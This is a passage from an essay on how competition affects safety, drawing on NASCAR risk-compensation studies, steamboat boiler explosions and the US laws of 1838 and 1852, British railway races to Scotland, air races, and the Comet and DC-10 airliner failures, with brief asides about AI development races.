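| Accidents | 100 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Risk to the driver per accident | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Injured drivers | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Injured people outside the cars | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |

If a device halves the risk of injury per accident, five drivers are injured instead of ten, provided the number of accidents stays the same. If accidents rise by 20 percent, six are injured, so riskier driving has cancelled one fifth of the gain. Accidents would have to double to cancel all of it. If a device cuts the risk per accident by a fraction *r*, its benefit disappears when accidents rise by *r* / (1 − *r*). A weak device therefore loses its benefit after a much smaller rise in accidents than a strong one does. For a device that cuts the risk by only 10 percent, a rise of about 11 percent is enough.

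People outside the cars have no such cushion. Any increase in accidents leaves them worse off, even when the total number of injuries falls.

### More accidents, fewer injuries

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong support for risk compensation. According to Building Speed, they analysed races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that making the cars 10 percent safer led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. They also followed five long-serving drivers, including Richard Petty and Bobby Allison, to check that the pattern didn't come from changes in who was racing. These drivers also had more accidents as their cars became safer.

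If 2 percent more recklessness means 2 percent more accidents, and 10 percent more safety means 10 percent less risk of injury in each accident, then injuries fall by about 8 percent instead of 10. Sobel and Nesbit also concluded that total injuries had fallen. Their results support Peltzman's claim that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more recklessly, but suggest that the response is smaller than he claimed.

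In Jayski's *Study* (2007), Nesbit predicted the effect of the Car of Tomorrow, a redesigned car with more safety features that NASCAR was about to introduce. He expected crashes to settle at a higher rate even after drivers had got used to it. Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013, a period that included the new car. *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* reports that he estimated a 10 percent improvement in safety raised recklessness by as much as 3.8 percent. The Car of Tomorrow, the HANS neck restraint and energy-absorbing walls together increased the number of wrecked cars by 3.6 percent.

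By the formula above, the three measures needed to cut the risk of injury per wreck by only about 3.5 percent to leave drivers better off, and they almost certainly cut it by far more. Four drivers in NASCAR's national series died in 2000 and early 2001, the last of them Dale Earnhardt, its biggest star. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported that over the next five years accidents became more common, but injuries fell and nobody died in some 3,000 crashes. The four deaths were unusually bad luck, so some improvement was likely even without the new measures. Still, Chattanooga Times Free Press' *NASCAR’s biggest safety improvements followed Dale Earnhardt’s death* cites a contributor's observation that no driver in the top three series had died of a fracture at the base of the skull since NASCAR required the neck restraint.

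### The people the neck restraint did not protect

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated the arrival of the neck restraint as a natural experiment, a sudden change that let them compare behaviour before and after. According to Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, this distinguished their work from Sobel and Nesbit's, whose data ended before the device arrived. Pope and Tollison found strong evidence that the rule requiring the restraint led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews, whom the device does not protect, at greater risk.

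The timing makes it hard to isolate the restraint's effect. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* dates the rule to 2001 and the first energy-absorbing walls to 2002, so drivers may have been responding to both. From 2004 NASCAR also decided its championship by a play-off, a format that encourages risk, according to *Building Speed*. But Pope and Tollison's finding is in the direction the theory predicts, and it resembles Peltzman's claim about pedestrians more closely than anything in the results for drivers does.

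NASCAR has sometimes put spectators first. O'Roark's *Safety at the racetrack* describes how Bobby Allison's car left the ground at 210 miles per hour at Talladega in 1987, tore down 100 feet of fencing and nearly reached the packed grandstand. One spectator lost an eye to debris. NASCAR responded by requiring restrictor plates, which limit the air reaching the engine, at its two fastest tracks. Qualifying speeds there fell from a peak of almost 213 miles per hour to just under 187 by 2001. Many drivers protested that the plates made racing more dangerous for them. Because the plates cap engine power, the cars tend to run in tight packs, and one crash at Talladega in October 2001 took out 16 of the 43 cars.

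Race organisers may not want to eliminate crashes. *The Demand for Aggressive Behavior in American Stock Car Racing* (von Allmen and Solow, 2011) found that more aggressive driving brought noticeably larger television audiences, after allowing for expected speed and how close the contest was. A change that produces more wrecks but fewer injured drivers is therefore good for NASCAR's business. This gives NASCAR a stronger reason to protect drivers than to discourage aggressive driving, which leaves people near the cars exposed to the extra risk.

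### When racing drivers take risks

Competition, like safety equipment, influences how drivers behave, and the evidence on competition is more directly relevant to the effects of rivalry.

Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied NASCAR's top series from 1990 to 2003. For each driver, they counted the rivals close enough to overtake him in the rankings and the places he could hope to gain. Drivers crashed more often when more rivals were close behind them in the rankings, while the chance of moving up had a weaker effect. Pressure from below mattered most once the rankings had become fairly stable, presumably because each driver then knew which rivals to worry about. Drivers were thus most inclined to take risks when they had a place to defend, whereas in the AI race experiment mentioned earlier, the players most inclined to take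 risks were those who had fallen behind.

Drivers who are close in the rankings may collide more often simply because they are also close on the track. Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, accounted for how far apart each pair of drivers started. They examined 732 Formula One races from 1970 to 2014, with 506 two-car collisions that put at least one of the cars out of the race. Two drivers were more likely to collide if they had beaten, and lost to, the same opponents that season. The researchers attribute this to neither driver accepting that he should give way.

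The effect appeared in good weather but not in bad, which fits risk compensation well. Because nobody chooses the weather, this comparison avoids the problem of careful drivers picking safer cars. But bad-weather races are presumably much rarer, so an effect in them would be harder to detect.

There is only weak evidence that bigger prizes make drivers reckless. In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) studied 28 NASCAR races from 1990. They tested whether races had more caution laps, which drivers complete slowly while crews clear the track, when there was a larger gap between the average prize for the top 20 finishers and the average for everyone else. Overall, they found no relationship. Where the gap was very large, an additional $1,000 in the gap was associated with over 10 percent more caution laps, but only three races had gaps well outside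 the usual range. The effect also shrank considerably when they added the Daytona race, which had the largest purse. They warned readers to treat the result very cautiously.

### Drivers and builders

The equipment studies measure how drivers responded when NASCAR gave all of them better protection. They show how much of a safety improvement remains once competitors have had the chance to take more risks to win. They don't compare strong rivalry with weak rivalry or show whether competition leads anyone to build a safer car.

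A driver who takes too much risk may be injured or killed, which limits how far he will go even in a close race. An engineer who skips a test doesn't face that danger, and is restrained instead by the prospect of losing customers, money or a licence. Crash counts for drivers don't measure how strong that restraint is.

Sobel and Nesbit suggest that the teams that build and repair the cars may make the most money at a lower level of safety than suits NASCAR as a whole, because safety equipment can be expensive and extra accidents mean extra repairs (quoted under *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour*). If so, teams left to themselves would buy less protection than NASCAR requires, even though the extra protection would benefit their own drivers.

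The one study that found complete compensation among racing drivers also covers a period when builders were changing the cars quickly. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them. Compensation can't have stayed complete, given how far deaths per race fell around 1980. Even in the earlier years, drivers may not have caused all of it. Designers were adding wings and slick tyres, so faster cars, rather than riskier driving, may have offset some of the protection.

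## Steamboats, express trains and air races: contests with few safety rules

American steamboat captains, British railway companies and early air racers competed on speed with no equivalent of the FIA, which can slow every Formula One car at once. Congress eventually regulated the steamboats, and the railways agreed among themselves to slow down. Air races continued until they ran out of challengers, money or willing hosts.

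### Why steamboat boilers burst

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, when a boiler on the Washington burst near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded nearly all of the crew. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats blew up over the next three decades on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and the Ohio, compared with 45 in the rest of the country.

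A western steamboat made its steam in long iron cylinders, typically 42 inches across with walls a quarter of an inch thick. The pull on the wall of such a boiler is:

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the iron is 9,240 pounds per square inch. Sound, cold wrought iron breaks at roughly 50,000, but rivet holes, rust and bad iron reduced the safety margin. The engine's power depended on steam pressure, so a captain who raised the pressure to go faster reduced the margin further.

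Steamboat boilers could also fail from overheating. Water inside the boiler kept the metal cool, but on most early boats the pump that supplied the water ran off the main drive shaft, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Captains kept the fires going at landings because raising steam again took time. The water boiled away, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. This is why the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

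Few engineers understood any of this. Steamboats spread faster than anyone could train people to run them, and some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the explosion of the Knoxville at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850. Earlier that day its engineer had turned down a pamphlet on explosions, saying he understood his business. The blast threw one boiler through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and into the ladies' cabin of another.

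### How much of this was due to racing

Newspapers and politicians often blamed steamboat explosions on racing. The first boat to reach a landing usually got the passengers and freight waiting there, and a reputation for speed attracted customers on later trips. To raise the pressure, some crews fed the fire with resin, turpentine or lard and weighed down or tied shut the safety valve, which is meant to release steam before the boiler bursts.

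Some people on the rivers replied that a race made an explosion less likely, because everyone was at his post and watching the machinery. That attention may have made explosions caused by low water less likely, but it couldn't stop a boiler from bursting under more pressure than its iron could bear.

Langlois and his co-authors call racing a "legendary but perhaps debatable" cause of explosions, and the counts partly support their doubt. Of 1,319 known boiler explosions on American steamboats up to the early twentieth century, only 41, or about 3 percent, happened during a reported race. Some of those cases are doubtful, such as the Ben Sherrod, which caught fire during a race in 1837 before anything on board exploded.

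Racing looks worse if we count deaths rather than explosions. Before 1851, boiler explosions destroyed about 250 American steamboats and killed more than 2,800 people. Fourteen of these boats had reportedly been racing, and between 366 and 588 people died on them. So reported racing was involved in about 6 percent of the explosions but roughly an eighth to a fifth of the deaths. Boats that raced were often large passenger boats, but reporters may also have looked harder for evidence of a race when many people had died.

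The Moselle, which exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, shows how hard it is to separate the causes of boiler explosions. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) reports that a rival had recently almost matched its speed, and that the Moselle's captain wanted to protect its reputation as the fastest boat on the water. Observers thought the steam looked unusually high, and one man left the boat in protest. The Moselle then stopped at a raft to pick up immigrants, and all four boilers burst as it pulled away. Estimates of the dead range from 81 to more than 150. The captain was showing off the boat's speed, but the explosion also came just after a stop, when explosions were most common.

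Passengers did little to restrain the captains. The Moselle was fuller than usual because people hoped to see how fast it could go, and Bunk's *When Deadly Steamboat Races Enthralled America* says thrill-seeking passengers sometimes urged captains to race. Captains were unlikely to compete on safety while so many customers rewarded speed.

Other explosions had nothing to do with racing. The Caledonia was heavily laden and running at ordinary pressure when its boiler exploded in 1830, killing nine people. In a report quoted in US Deadly Events' *1830 — Apr 18, steamer Caledonia boiler explosion*, the Commissioner of Patents blamed an original defect in the boiler and wrote that the boat was "not racing nor trying a brag trip".

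But counting only explosions during races understates the effect of competition. A historian in BackStory's *Segment from That Lawless Stream* describes how early profits drew more boats onto the rivers, until owners were running them faster, at night and when the water was low to keep their share of the trade. A captain who kept the fires burning at a landing with no rival in sight was saving time for the same commercial reason as a captain in a race. Rushing on ordinary trips probably killed more people than racing did, though nobody can count those deaths separately.

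### Safer per mile, deadlier per year

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of traffic. The table groups their yearly figures. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1831 | 4 | 31 | 40 | 297 |
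| 1832–1838 | 9 | 103 | 22 | 257 |
| 1839–1845 | 9 | 64 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–1852 | 13 | 158 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–1860 | 6 | 72 | 2 | 28 |

Before the law of 1852, the steamboat trade was fiercely competitive and had almost no effective regulation, yet boiler explosions per person-mile fell by about four fifths and deaths from them by about two thirds. But traffic grew so much that five times as many people died each year. A passenger in 1850 was much safer than one in 1830, but the public was right to think that boilers were killing more people than ever. These figures leave out fires, collisions and boats that hit submerged trees.

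Langlois and colleagues attribute the early improvement to many small changes in machinery and practice, and perhaps to a shift towards boats with a single owner, who had more reason to train and watch the crew. The most important invention was probably the "doctor" pump, which came into wide use shortly before 1852. It had its own engine, so it could fill the boilers while the boat stood at a landing. Captains could then keep steam up without running the boilers dry. Competition plausibly contributed to this safety gain, since the pump protected the boilers without delaying the boat.

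Competition did much less to explain why boilers burst. When the Treasury sent out two investigators in 1830, steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. The government then paid for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a society of craftsmen and scientists in Philadelphia. Its researchers heated small boilers under controlled conditions and blew some up in a quarry. They showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, though many steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump could. But the Institute's report reached few people on the rivers. Only 500 separate copies appeared, and the government didn't print 10,000 copies of a document with long extracts from it until 1849.

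### Why the law of 1838 failed and the law of 1852 worked

Ten weeks after the Moselle exploded, the U.S. Congress passed its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Owners had to get their boilers inspected every six months, but the inspector's only income was the $5 that the owner paid for each inspection. The law set no test, so the inspector only had to give an opinion on whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use". Owners also had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", but nobody examined or licensed the engineers.

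To prevent explosions at landings, the law required captains to open the safety valve whenever they stopped. This lowered the pressure, but it also let water escape as steam while the pump wasn't running.

Congress relied heavily on punishment after accidents. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in lawsuits courts presumed that an explosion was due to negligence unless the owner showed otherwise. But victims brought few suits, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing, and this weakened owners' incentive to be careful. In 1843 Congress was still asking for advice on the best way to test a boiler. Explosions per mile fell after 1838, but they had been falling about as fast before, and Langlois and his co-authors found no significant effect of the law.

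In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced most of this system for passenger steamers. Inspectors had to fill each boiler with cold water every year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working limit. A weak boiler would leak or split without the violent release of energy from escaping steam. For a new boiler of the standard size, the working limit was 110 pounds per square inch and the test pressure was 165. Boats needed a water supply that worked whether or not they were moving, and inspectors could lock one safety valve so that the crew could not reach it.

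The government examined engineers and pilots, licensed them for a year at a time and could revoke the licence. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve risked a $200 fine and 18 months in prison, even if nothing exploded. Nine supervising inspectors on government salaries oversaw the local inspectors. Captains still raced, but these rules banned the most dangerous ways of winning.

Many western owners wanted a better system, including licences for engineers. Langlois and his co-authors suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, in which each owner gains by cutting corners alone but all lose when everyone does it. Owners who hired cheap, untrained engineers saved money, which put those who refused at a disadvantage until the law applied to everyone.

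Congress's new safety rules took effect on the western rivers in January 1853, and explosions fell sharply. The economists' projection of the earlier trend implies about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but there were 47. As a check, the economists also tested for the effect of an imaginary law in 1848 or 1850 and found none. Projected explosions were more than four times the actual number in 1853 but less than twice the actual number in 1860, so part of the law's effect may have been to bring forward improvements that were coming anyway. The doctor pump and better gauges, for example, were already spreading before the law sped up their adoption.

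The new system exempted ferries, tugs, towboats and steamers under 150 tons, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*. The Treasury also put the Evans safety guard, an automatic device meant to warn of overheating, on hundreds of boats. Bernhardt found that the guard apparently worked badly and that engineers resented losing control of their machinery. They had got rid of the device by the early 1860s.

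Inspection didn't prevent haste either. When the Ocean Spray's crew lost control of a race near St. Louis in 1858, at least 20 people died, and inspectors then revoked the engineer's licence, as Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions* reported. In 1865 the captain of the Sultana accepted a quick patch on a leaking boiler because he wanted to collect the fare for a large load of freed Union prisoners before another boat could. More than 1,100 people died when the boilers exploded. Captains still raced after that, most famously in 1870, when the Robert E. Lee beat the Natchez from New Orleans to St. Louis without an explosion. By then railways were taking the passengers whose fares had made fast riverboats profitable.

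### The railway races to Scotland

In Britain, two groups of railway companies ran express trains between London and Scotland, one up the east coast and the other up the west. In late 1887 the East Coast companies opened their fastest train to third-class passengers. The West Coast companies were losing traffic, so the next summer they cut an hour from their journey to Edinburgh. The East Coast companies then cut their own time, and for several weeks both sides kept announcing faster trains, sometimes with almost no notice, while bookmakers took bets.

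In 1895 they raced again, this time overnight to Aberdeen. The two routes met at Kinnaber Junction, 38 miles short of the city, and whichever train reached it second had to follow the other in.

| Journey from London | Scheduled time before | Fastest run | Scheduled time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh 1888, East Coast | 9 h 0 min | 7 h 27 min | 8 h 15 min |
| Edinburgh 1888, West Coast | 10 h 0 min | 7 h 38 min | 8 h 30 min |
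| Aberdeen 1895, East Coast | 11 h 20 min | 8 h 40 min | 10 h 20 min |
| Aberdeen 1895, West Coast | 11 h 40 min | 8 h 32 min | 11 h 0 min |

Locomotives had improved, but in 1888 the companies saved as much time by cutting stops and delays as by running faster. In 1895 they also shortened the trains. The record West Coast train pulled only three carriages on its last stretch, so a slower train had to follow with the other passengers.

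The companies took risks with their passengers. One night in 1895, an East Coast train approached the curves at Portobello, near Edinburgh, at over 80 mph, where the limit was 15. Three railway journalists on board fell to the floor. At Cupar in Fife, workers pushed the rails back into place every night because the express had shifted them by about three inches. Nobody died in either summer's racing, partly through luck.

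The law also gave the railway companies that raced in 1895 better protection than they had in 1888. In 1889, in an accident unrelated to racing, a runaway excursion train at Armagh in Ireland killed about 80 people, many of them children. Parliament responded that year by making automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains, along with signalling rules that kept trains apart.

The Preston derailment happened in July 1896, after the racing had stopped. A West Coast express ran through the station at roughly 40 to 45 mph, on a curve with a limit of 10 mph, and left the rails, killing one passenger. The official inquiry found that neither of the train's two drivers had ever taken a train through Preston without stopping. The company had removed the stop to save time without making sure its drivers knew how to pass through safely.

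### An agreement that held for about 35 years

The railways had already tried once to limit their racing, agreeing in August 1888 on minimum journey times to Edinburgh. But the West Coast route to Aberdeen didn't pass through Edinburgh, so the agreement didn't limit speeds on it. By July 1895 an East Coast company was breaking the Edinburgh limit to keep up with the West Coast trains.

After Preston, the two sides agreed that no train would take less than eight hours from London to Edinburgh or Glasgow. The agreement lasted until the early 1930s, with one lapse. In 1901 a train on a third route, through the Midlands, threatened to reach Edinburgh just ahead of the East Coast express. One of the East Coast companies ignored the limit, and a West Coast company also put on fast trains, but after a few days the third route's operators backed down and the earlier journey times returned.

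Several things made the agreement easy to keep. There were only two main rivals, and nobody could quickly build another route to Scotland. Anyone with a watch could spot a breach, whereas breaches of proposed agreements to slow AI development would be much harder to detect. A company that broke the limit could expect its rival to respond within days, so it would gain little before both were again paying to run fast, nearly empty trains. Even the winners had doubted that racing was worth it. Few passengers wanted to reach Aberdeen at half past four in the morning, and one East Coast manager agreed with another about the "childishness of the whole business".

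The agreement probably made the trains safer, but it also spared the companies the cost of competing and left passengers with slower journeys. Eight hours was about the scheduled time in 1889, and for a generation the companies had little reason to build faster expresses, even after better engines and track would have made higher speeds safe. They competed in other ways instead. In 1928, for example, the East Coast ran the Flying Scotsman to Edinburgh without a stop, but the journey still took more than eight hours.

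After the limit ended, some of the old habits returned. On a press run in 1937, a West Coast locomotive reached 114 mph two miles short of Crewe. It entered a series of junctions at 57 mph, where the speed limit was 20, and barely stayed on the track. The company made no further attempt at the record. The next year the East Coast's Mallard reached 126 mph, which is still the record for steam.

### Ocean flights for prize money

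Early fliers mostly competed for prizes and records. Six men died trying to win a $25,000 prize for flying between New York and Paris before Charles Lindbergh won it in May 1927. The pineapple magnate James Dole then offered $25,000 for first place and $10,000 for second in a race from California to Hawaii that August.

The route crossed about 2,400 miles of open sea to a small group of islands. Two other crews had already made the flight before the race began, so the contestants were risking their lives for money and fame. Three men died in crashes before the start. Inspectors disqualified two entrants, and eight aircraft lined up. Two crashed on take-off, two turned back, two disappeared over the Pacific and two reached Hawaii. One of the crews that had turned back made repairs, went to look for the missing aircraft and disappeared too.

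Ten people died in all, including Mildred Doran, a 22-year-old schoolteacher flying as a passenger. A fixed date and a large prize had drawn crews who weren't ready, and the inspectors could keep out only the worst prepared. The event also seems to have produced little new technology. The winning aircraft, a Travel Air 5000, was a type built as a small airliner, so here the racers were borrowing from ordinary aviation.

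### The Schneider Trophy and the American races

The Schneider Trophy, an international race for seaplanes, has a much better claim to have advanced technology. The winner averaged about 87 mph in 1914 and 340 mph in 1931. Governments paid for most of the later entries, and military pilots flew them. For the last race, Rolls-Royce developed an engine of about 825 horsepower into one that produced over 2,300. Its engineers learned a great deal about superchargers, cooling and special fuels, and they used much of this knowledge in the Merlin engine that powered the Spitfire fighter.

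These gains did not make the racers safer. The engines had to last only one short race, and the aircraft had tiny wings and landed very fast. Pilots from Britain, France and Italy all died while preparing for the 1931 contest. France and Italy couldn't get their aircraft ready in time, so Britain flew the course alone. It was Britain's third win in a row, which under the rules let it keep the trophy permanently and ended the series.

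In the United States, the National Air Races drew huge crowds between the wars. Women held their own cross-country derby in 1929, and 15 of the 20 starters finished. Marvel Crosson died during the race, apparently after carbon monoxide poisoning made her lose control. Jimmy Doolittle, who won the Schneider Trophy in 1925 and the main American closed-course race in 1932, gave up racing soon afterwards because he thought too many pilots were dying for what the sport contributed.

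Doolittle's career also included safety work that was separate from racing. In 1929 he took off, flew a short course and landed without being able to see out of the cockpit, using gyroscopic instruments and a radio beam. The Guggenheim Fund, a charitable foundation, had paid for the work to make flying safer. No air race rewarded the ability to fly in cloud and darkness, though it mattered far more to airline passengers than another 100 mph.

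Air racers were among the first to show what streamlined engine covers, retractable wheels and high-octane fuel could do, and airliners soon used all three. But airlines were also pushing manufacturers in the same direction. In the 1934 race from England to Australia, a Dutch DC-2 airliner carrying passengers and mail came second, behind a purpose-built racer. A faster engine can help safety indirectly, by giving a pilot more power to climb away from trouble, but it's much harder to find a major protection for airline passengers that began as a way to win races.

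After the Second World War, private owners raced surplus fighters at Cleveland. In 1949 Bill Odom lost control of a modified P-51 Mustang and crashed into a house, killing himself, a young mother and her baby. Cleveland held no races the following year.

### Reno

Air racing of this kind returned in 1964 near Reno, Nevada. The fastest class again used fighters from the 1940s, which owners modified heavily. Airliners had long since moved to jets, so their designers had little left to learn from these races.

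For 47 years, the people who died at the Reno air races were pilots and others taking part. The dangers included collisions and structural failure. Gary Levitz died in 1999 when his aircraft, which combined Mustang and Learjet parts, broke up. In 2007 there were three fatal crashes in four days. On 16 September 2011, a Mustang called The Galloping Ghost crashed among the spectators, killing its pilot, Jimmy Leeward, and ten people on the ground, and injuring at least 69 others.

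The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the crash to old, deteriorated locknut inserts in the tail, which had let the screws holding a trim tab work loose. A trim tab is a small hinged surface that helps to hold the aircraft level. At racing speed the loose tab began to flutter, its linkage broke, and the aircraft pitched up so violently that Leeward almost certainly lost consciousness at once.

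Besides the worn screws, which could have failed on any old aircraft, the investigators blamed how the team had prepared the aircraft for racing. The team had made major modifications without documenting or testing them, and Leeward had flown at racing speeds without adequate flight tests. Testing would have taken time and money, and might have shown that the aircraft had to fly more slowly. The board recommended engineering checks on heavily modified racers and better protection for the crowd.

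The races went ahead in 2012, on a course slightly further from the grandstand and with much more expensive insurance. No more spectators died at Reno, but pilots did. Lee Behel, who had founded one of the racing classes, died in 2014 when part of his aircraft failed in flight. In 2023 the local airport authority decided to end the races there, citing public safety and the growth of the area around the airport. Two pilots died on the last day of the final Reno event when their aircraft collided as they came in to land. The organisers moved the races to Roswell, New Mexico, where they resumed in 2025.

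## Airliner makers: the Comet, the DC-10 and the 737 MAX

Air racers mostly risked their own lives, but when an airliner maker takes a risk to get ahead of a rival, passengers and crew bear most of the danger. Makers have strong reasons to hurry, because a new airliner is very expensive to develop and an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on one company's aircraft tends to keep buying them. Official inquiries have examined three cases in detail. In each, one aircraft had a serious accident, others of the same type kept flying or returned to service, and one of them then crashed for what was probably the same reason.

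### The Comet: cracks at the windows

De Havilland, a British company, built only military aircraft during the Second World War and needed a civil one to sell afterwards. American companies led the market for large propeller airliners. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland chose to use its experience with jet fighters to get ahead of its competitors rather than build another conventional airliner. The state airline BOAC agreed to buy Comets in January 1947, two and a half years before the first one flew. The Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952, more than two years before Boeing's first jet airliner prototype flew.

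To fly economically, the Comet had to have as light a structure as possible and cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The pressure in its cabin was 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, about 50 percent more than the usual difference. Like a steamboat boiler, the cabin was a thin metal shell under pressure, but it stretched and relaxed on every flight. Metal can eventually crack under a repeated load that it could easily carry once, which engineers call fatigue.

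Engineers had studied fatigue for about a century, and by 1951 they knew that gusts could wear out an aircraft's wings. But nobody realised until mid-1952, when the Comet was already in service, that pressure cabins also needed special precautions against fatigue. De Havilland had designed the cabin to be stronger than any country required and tested sections of it to twice the working pressure. The company believed a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue, and Britain's Air Registration Board agreed.

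In June 1953 the board proposed that makers should also test cabins by pressurising them 15,000 times. De Havilland tested the front section of a Comet cabin this way, but at a lower pressure than the board had proposed. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so it found the result reassuring.

The result was misleading because De Havilland had put the same section through the double-pressure test before the fatigue test, and this had probably made it more durable than any Comet in service. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch in the skin around the window corners, less than half of what the alloy could bear. Government engineers later estimated the stress at the very edge as 43,000. Doubling the pressure should have raised that to 86,000, well above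 the alloy's breaking strength of about 65,000. The section survived because the most heavily loaded metal stretched slightly and stayed stretched, which relieved the stress there when the section returned to working pressure.

Even a fair test of one cabin would have proved little, because at such high stresses one structure can survive nine or more times as many flights as another that is supposedly identical.

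On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet services the next day. A committee from the airline, the maker and the Air Registration Board decided that fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications. The government's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found the cause but thought that "everything humanly possible" had been done. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet crashed near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21.

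The government withdrew the Comet's certificate and had its research establishment at Farnborough test a complete aircraft. Engineers put the cabin in a tank of water, so that a failure wouldn't destroy the evidence, and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights. It burst at a window corner after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real ones. Wreckage from the Elba crash showed fatigue at the corner of a window in the cabin roof. Salvage crews recovered too little wreckage from the Naples crash to settle its cause, the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955), though fatigue could explain it too.

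Ignorance explains the Comet's faulty cabin better than competition does. The court found no negligence, and nobody at the inquiry suggested that de Havilland had knowingly taken unnecessary risks. The company had spent nearly six years on the aircraft and tested it more than the rules required. Competition gave it a reason to use a new technology early and keep the structure light, but a company without rivals would also have wanted a light aircraft. Competitive pressure more plausibly influenced the decision to resume flights without knowing the cause, since Britain had a lead to protect, but there is little direct evidence that this swayed anyone.

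Publishing the findings helped the companies that were trying to catch up with de Havilland. The court's report explained the failure in detail, and *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* (Walker, 1956) described Farnborough's test methods in an engineering journal. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled visitors from American manufacturers admitting that the same failure could have happened to them. Cunningham was not a neutral witness, and Boeing's prototype flew only weeks after the tank test, so Boeing must have chosen its basic structure before it knew the result. But makers could use the findings in the airliners they later built and tested. A redesigned Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958. Boeing's larger 707 followed three weeks later and soon outsold it.

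### The DC-10: a door that looked locked

The second race was much closer. Around 1970 McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed each developed a three-engine wide-body airliner for largely the same customers. Boeing was already selling the larger 747, and few people thought the market could support three wide-body makers. Lockheed lost months when its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt in early 1971. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 entered service that August, and Lockheed's L-1011 followed in April 1972.

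Many aircraft doors are plugs, slightly larger than their frames, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so the latches had to hold them shut against the pressure. An electric motor turned hooks around rollers on the door sill. If the hooks turned far enough, the pressure could not force them back, but if they stopped short, the load passed to two bolts in the motor's mounting.

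The DC-10's cargo door had a safeguard in case its hooks didn't close fully. When a baggage handler pulled down the outside handle, pins were supposed to slide behind the hooks and a small vent door was supposed to close. If the hooks were in the wrong place, they would block the pins, and the vent would stay open and keep the cabin from pressurizing. But a strong handler could bend the linkage, which let the handle go down and the vent close even though the pins weren't in place. A badly adjusted switch could also turn off the warning light in the cockpit.

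The passenger floor made this fault deadly. When a cargo door blew off, air left the hold faster than cabin air could flow down through the floor vents. At 11,000 feet, the pressure difference was about 5 pounds per square inch, or about 3.5 tonnes on each square metre of floor. The floor collapsed, and the cables that controlled the tail ran underneath it.

McDonnell Douglas had plenty of warning about the DC-10's doors. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that one blew off during a pressure test in 1970 and that inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew about it. In May 1972 the company recommended thicker wiring for the latch motors because three airlines had found that the motors sometimes failed to work the latches. Its bulletin, quoted in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, near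 Windsor* (1973), presented these failures as a cause of delays.

Two weeks later, on 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the aircraft was lightly loaded, and the pilots landed it by using the engines to help steer. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries. Investigators recommended that McDonnell Douglas make it impossible to close the handle on an unlocked door and reduce the effect on the floor of a sudden loss of cabin pressure.

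The FAA drafted an airworthiness directive, an order that would have forced every airline to fix the door. McDonnell Douglas proposed sending service bulletins instead, and the FAA's head agreed. The FAA's own account describes this as unprecedented for such an urgent safety problem. John Fielder explains in *DC-10 Case* that a public directive would have drawn attention to the door and given Lockheed an advantage. The law at the time also required the FAA to promote the aviation industry as well as regulate it.

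Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that made the doors, thought the fixes were inadequate. In a memo on 27 June 1972, he recalled the failed pressure test and warned that the DC-10 was inherently prone to disaster if it lost pressure suddenly. Convair's managers did not pass on his warning. According to Fielder, the contract required Convair to raise objections at the design stage or pay for later changes, and the company feared a large bill for modifying finished aircraft.

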